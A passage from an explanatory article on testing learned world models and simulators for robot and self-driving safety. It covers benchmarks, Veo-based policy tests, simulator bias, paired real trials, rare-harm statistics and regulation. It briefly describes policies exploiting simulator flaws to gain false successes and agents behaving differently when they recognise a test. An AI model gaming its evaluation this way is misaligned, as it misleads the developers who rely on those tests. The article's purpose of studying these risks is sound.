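| Around the back | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Model A's estimates are off by an average of 7.3 percentage points and Model B's by only 2.8. But Model A's errors do no harm here, because its estimates rule out the same route as the reference and rank the same route safest. Model B's estimates allow the straight route, which the planner will probably take because it is the shortest.

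A test on the real system could go like this:

1. Fix a starting situation and a set of plans that includes some known to be safe and some known to be dangerous.
2. Score every plan in the world model.
3. Run the same plans in an independent simulator, or on a test bench with a dummy hand.
4. Count dangerous plans that the model approved separately from safe plans that it rejected. Also calculate the regret, which is the reference value of the best acceptable plan minus that of the plan the model chose.
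5. Repeat the test with the hand missing from the estimated scene, with the hand a few centimetres out of place, with longer rollouts, and with a planner that searches harder.

The last step shows which errors change the decision. Developers should also record how often the planner proposes a safe route at all, since accurate scoring doesn't help if none of the proposed routes is safe. Wang and colleagues present the paired comparison as a recommendation because they found no established protocol for it. The comparison is only as reliable as the independent simulator it uses as a reference. If that simulator also leaves out the hand, both will rate the straight route as safe and the test will find no error.

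### Three benchmarks for world models

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, whose public leaderboard opened in July 2026, is close to this paired test but scores reward instead of safety. It gives a world model a short history of observations and five action sequences, four that look alike and one random. The model predicts the reward of each, and the program picks the highest. Reka has already run all five in the original environment, usually a game or a conventional robot simulator, so it can calculate

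*normalized regret = (best reward − reward of the chosen sequence) / (best reward − reward of the random sequence)*

In one task, where a robot arm has to press a button, the five action sequences actually earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33 points. A model that picks the second best has a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33), or about 0.59, even though it avoided the three worst options. A second score compares predicted and actual rewards, which identifies models that chose well by luck. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model stays accurate while an agent keeps reacting to its predictions.

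Yang's *WorldGym* runs a robot policy inside a video model that starts from a single real image, and a vision-language model judges whether the policy succeeds. Success rates in the video model correlated strongly with real-world rates and preserved the ranking of different policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints. Realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate.

*WorldArena 2.0* uses two conventional simulators and a real two-armed robot to measure how useful world models are for planning, generating training data and practice. Practice in the best learned simulators raised success from 44% to 75% on one task and from 55% to 71% on another. With practice in the simulator used for the final test, success reached 87% and 79%.

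Its planning results are a reason not to rely on simulated tests. TesserAct was the best of six models on the LIBERO simulator, completing 38% of attempts, but it completed only 0% and 30% on two real-robot tasks. CogVideoX completed 2% on LIBERO, then 0% and 50% on the same real tasks. All the real-robot rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests few attempts, so the exact figures mean little. Still, results on the two simulators matched each other much more closely than they matched results on the real robot.

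The three benchmarks measure different things. A developer choosing between policies would learn most from a test like WorldGym's. A developer who wants to plan with a world model needs a measure of regret, as in WorldModelGym, and then physical trials like those in *WorldArena 2.0*. None of the three uses injury avoidance as its main score.

### Google DeepMind's tests with Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), is the largest published comparison of this kind. The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a given series of movements. It then tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

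The team tested ordinary conditions with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates correlated with the real ones but were lower.

The team next used an image generator to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the starting picture, and recreated these scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble, background changes less, and extra toys the least. In the videos, the robot reached for a more familiar banana when asked for a pink brush, which suggested a reason for the trouble with unfamiliar objects.

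Some scenes tested safety. The team generated pairs of requests and pictures, then used a language model to keep only those in which the robot had to consider both the words and the picture to act safely. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand near the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team set up both situations with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

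This is good evidence that a learned simulator can find dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. But the team gives only examples and doesn't report what share of dangerous behaviours Veo finds, so a test that found none would be weak evidence of safety. *StressDream* (2026), which steers video models towards bad outcomes to test policies, acknowledges that it can't produce a plausible outcome the model hasn't learned. Veo also struggled with contact involving small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

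Simpler methods can also find some weaknesses. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited a robot's camera images and measured how unusual the edited images were for its policy, without predicting any movement. Across twelve altered conditions and more than 500 real trials, predicted and real success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average. These predictions are accurate enough to help decide where to collect more data, but far too rough to certify a robot as safe.

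### How a pessimistic score can hide optimism

Veo's low success rates can be consistent with the optimism bias that MiraBench found in other models, because the two studies measured different things. MiraBench measured how often a model shows success for actions that should fail. A policy's overall success rate in the simulator also depends on how often the simulator shows failure for attempts that would really succeed.

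Let *p* be the real success rate, *m* the share of real successes that the simulator shows as failures, and *f* the share of real failures that it shows as successes. Then

*predicted success = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f*

Suppose the simulator predicts failure for 30% of real successes (*m*) and success for 20% of real failures (*f*). A strong policy with a real success rate of 80% gets a predicted rate of 0.56 + 0.04, or 60%. A weak policy with a real rate of 20% gets 0.14 + 0.16, or 30%. The simulator ranks the two policies correctly but underrates the strong one, even though it counts some of that policy's failures as successes.

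Measurements on other models show the same pattern. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, compared predicted and real success for three policies on four tasks. The line that best fitted the results was

*predicted = 0.76 × real + 18.4*

with both rates in percent. Along this line, the simulator gives 18% to a policy that always fails and 94% to one that always succeeds, and it overrates every policy whose real success rate is below about 77%. After the team added simulated failures to the training data, these figures became 11%, 93% and 58%. In *GroundedDream* (2026), too, existing models overrated weak policies most, which made weak and strong policies look more alike. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces most of the excess in its baseline model to failed grasps that the model completed. By contrast, a video model in *PrimeSim* (2026) underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12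 to 18 percentage points.

Models also differ in how biased they are. In a hand-labelled sample, Yang and colleagues judged 83% of one MiraBench model's clips over-optimistic and 3% of another's. The Gemini Robotics Team didn't report *m* and *f* separately, so the formula shows that Veo could be optimistic about failing actions and still get low scores, but not whether it is. Developers need to know *f* for dangerous actions, and they can't work it out from an overall success rate.

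A small number of real trials can correct the overall rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials both in reality and in simulation, and use the difference to adjust a much larger set of simulated trials:

*estimated success = average in the large simulated set + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials*

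If 1,000 simulated trials give 60%, and 50 paired trials give 80% in reality and 62% in simulation, the estimate is 60 + (80 − 62), or 78%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid even if the simulator is biased, provided the trials are a random sample of the conditions that matter. With a physics-based simulator, the method needed 20–25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision. This reduction disappears if the simulator is too inaccurate.

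### What a correct ranking leaves out

A simulator can predict how often a policy fails and still be wrong about how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) compared seven world models with 6,900 reference runs, most of them in conventional simulators and 400 on a real humanoid robot. In one example, the robot dropped a cloth it had picked up correctly, while the world model showed it reaching for the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, but a developer who saw only the world model's version would try to fix the wrong fault.

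On one set of simulated tasks, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. All seven models, including the one that best predicted the policies' success rates, were poor at predicting the stage at which different policies would fail.

The researchers also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy start to fail, such as moving the basket. The models underestimated the effect of these changes on the success rate in 95% of their responses. If moving a cup 5 centimetres towards the edge of the counter cut the arm's real success rate from 90% to 30%, a model might predict a fall to only 80%. A developer who used the model to decide where the arm may work would set the limits too wide.

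How well a simulated test ranks policies also depends on how the test works. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success for six policies, each evaluated in 90 sessions. But the world model received the policy's sequence of actions in advance. In a test like Veo's, the policy reacts to each predicted image, so one wrong image can change the actions it chooses from then on.

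### Training and testing in the same model

As Jiang and colleagues warn, a policy that practises in a flawed world model can learn to pursue successes that exist only in the model. A test in the same model will then count those false successes as real ones. Running more simulated trials will reduce the random error in the score but won't correct this mistake, because every trial uses the same flawed model.

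A simulator that has ranked other policies correctly may still misrank a new policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits one of the simulator's flaws (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026).

Veo correctly ranked the eight policies, which were trained on recordings of people operating real robots. These policies had no opportunity to learn Veo's mistakes, so the result doesn't show that Veo could also correctly rank policies trained inside it.

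A second world model is a useful check on the first only if its errors differ, so it needs different training data as well as different software. Physical trials provide the most independent check. Developers should keep some of these trials out of training, because a test set becomes less independent each time they retrain the simulator to pass it.

### How many clean trials show that a harm is rare

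If each lift has a probability *p* of injuring someone and the lifts are independent, the chance of seeing no injury in *n* lifts is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,600 trials without an injury, the upper limit is 3/1,600, or about 0.19%. An arm that makes 1,000 lifts a day could still injure someone nearly twice a day. To show that injuries occur in fewer than one lift in a million, developers would need 3 million injury-free trials. At one lift a minute, day and night, that would take almost six years.

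The Veo study's 1,600 trials don't support even the limit of 0.19%, because they measured task success rather than injuries and were divided among eight policies. If each policy had 200 trials and caused no injuries, the limit on each policy's injury rate would be 1.5%. Similar trials also provide less evidence than independent ones. For example, lifting the same cup beside the same dummy hand a thousand times provides little evidence about whether the robot would injure a child who reaches across the counter.

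Developers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a hand is within the arm's reach in 1% of lifts, and injuries can happen only then. If the arm makes 1,600 clean lifts with a dummy hand within reach, the limit for all lifts becomes 1% of 0.19%, or about one in 53,000. This figure holds only if the 1% is right and the dummy tests cover the ways real hands move.

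A robot arm still needs real test lifts after millions of simulated lifts without an injury. The simulated lifts put an upper limit only on the injury rate in the simulator. If the simulator can't represent a certain kind of contact, there will be no simulated injuries from that contact, however dangerous the arm is.

### Driving has the largest real record

Waymo, which introduced its learned world simulator in February 2026, has far more real-world experience than any developer of robot arms. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, which found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the amount of driving makes it much stronger evidence about behaviour than a few hundred laboratory trials.

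The record is less conclusive about deaths, which are much rarer. Even if a fleet drove 270 million miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on its fatal crash rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the average for American drivers. The record also covers the whole system, including its sensors, driving software and operating rules, so it can't show how much the world simulator contributed.

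A good average can hide a specific weakness, as events on freeways showed in November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. The cars kept driving on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one had no fix yet.

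These events show the value of evidence from sustained operation, but they don't show that the simulator was at fault. Engineers may not have simulated such a closure, the driving software may also have handled it badly in a test, or the cause may lie elsewhere. The company and the regulator could restrict one kind of road while the cars kept working on others. A developer of home robots would need a similar way to withdraw one task without waiting for a new model.

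### What the rules require of simulated evidence

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows simulated tests but requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. The version adopted in August 2022 lists five properties to assess: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Manufacturers must compare the simulation with physical tests and describe its uncertainty. Approval also involves an audit and tests of the vehicle.

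The regulation suggests a target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show this from driving alone. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 600 million miles, more than twice the distance in Waymo's analysis. The manufacturer therefore has to rely partly on simulation and engineering arguments to show that a vehicle meets the target before it is approved.

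UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, takes a similar approach. Manufacturers may use simulation to verify the safety concept, especially for situations that are hard to create on a track or a road. They have to show that the tool is valid for those situations and that its results agree with physical tests. Both rules predate today's video world models. A manufacturer could find it straightforward to compare simulated results with physical tests for ordinary driving, but very hard to do so for the rare events that a generative model produces.

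Robot safety rules focus more on the installed machine. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, sets force and pressure limits for robots that may touch people. Installers normally check that robots meet these limits by measuring the force of the actual arm. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, also requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

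A robot that can detect people doesn't necessarily meet safety standards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area, but adds that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Anyone who installs such a robot near people still needs to provide separate protection.

### A staged sequence of tests

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes testing in stages that gradually become more realistic and could do more harm, from written requirements to a limited pilot. The sequence below combines those stages with the tests that Wang and colleagues recommend, again using the cup-lifting arm as the example.

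| Step | What the developers do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set limits | Specify the permitted kitchens, objects and speeds, and what counts as unacceptable contact | Established in driving and industrial robotics |
| 2. Test predictions | Check hidden hands, weak grips and failed lifts separately from ordinary lifts | Proposal; no agreed test for world models exists |
| 3. Test decisions | Compare the same plans in the world model and an independent reference | Proposal |
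| 4. Test the policy in simulation | Use a simulator in which it didn't train, and correct the results with paired real trials | Checking simulators against reality is established in driving; relying on a learned one is experimental |
| 5. Test the real computers | Connect them to simulated sensors and motors, then add delays and faults | Established engineering practice |
| 6. Test the real arm | Use a dummy hand, measure contact forces, and try the safety filter and emergency stop | Established for robots, although methods for learned filters are still experimental |
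| 7. Run a limited pilot | First let the new software propose actions without controlling the arm, then use it at a few supervised sites | Established in driving |
| 8. Monitor and update | Record near misses, repeat earlier tests after each update, and restore the old version if results get worse | Monitoring is established; a full safety review after every world-model update is a proposal |

The developers should set the pass marks before they see the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to relax a limit that the arm narrowly misses. They should also test the complete version they plan to release, because a new world model can change which plans the arm chooses and make an old alarm threshold useless. If the agent can recognize a test, results from ordinary supervised work deserve more weight than those from staged scenes.

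If the arm fails a test, it should go back to an earlier step. If it hits the dummy hand in step 6 after passing steps 3 and 4, the developers need to correct the simulator as well as the arm, then repeat the simulated tests that didn't reveal the danger.
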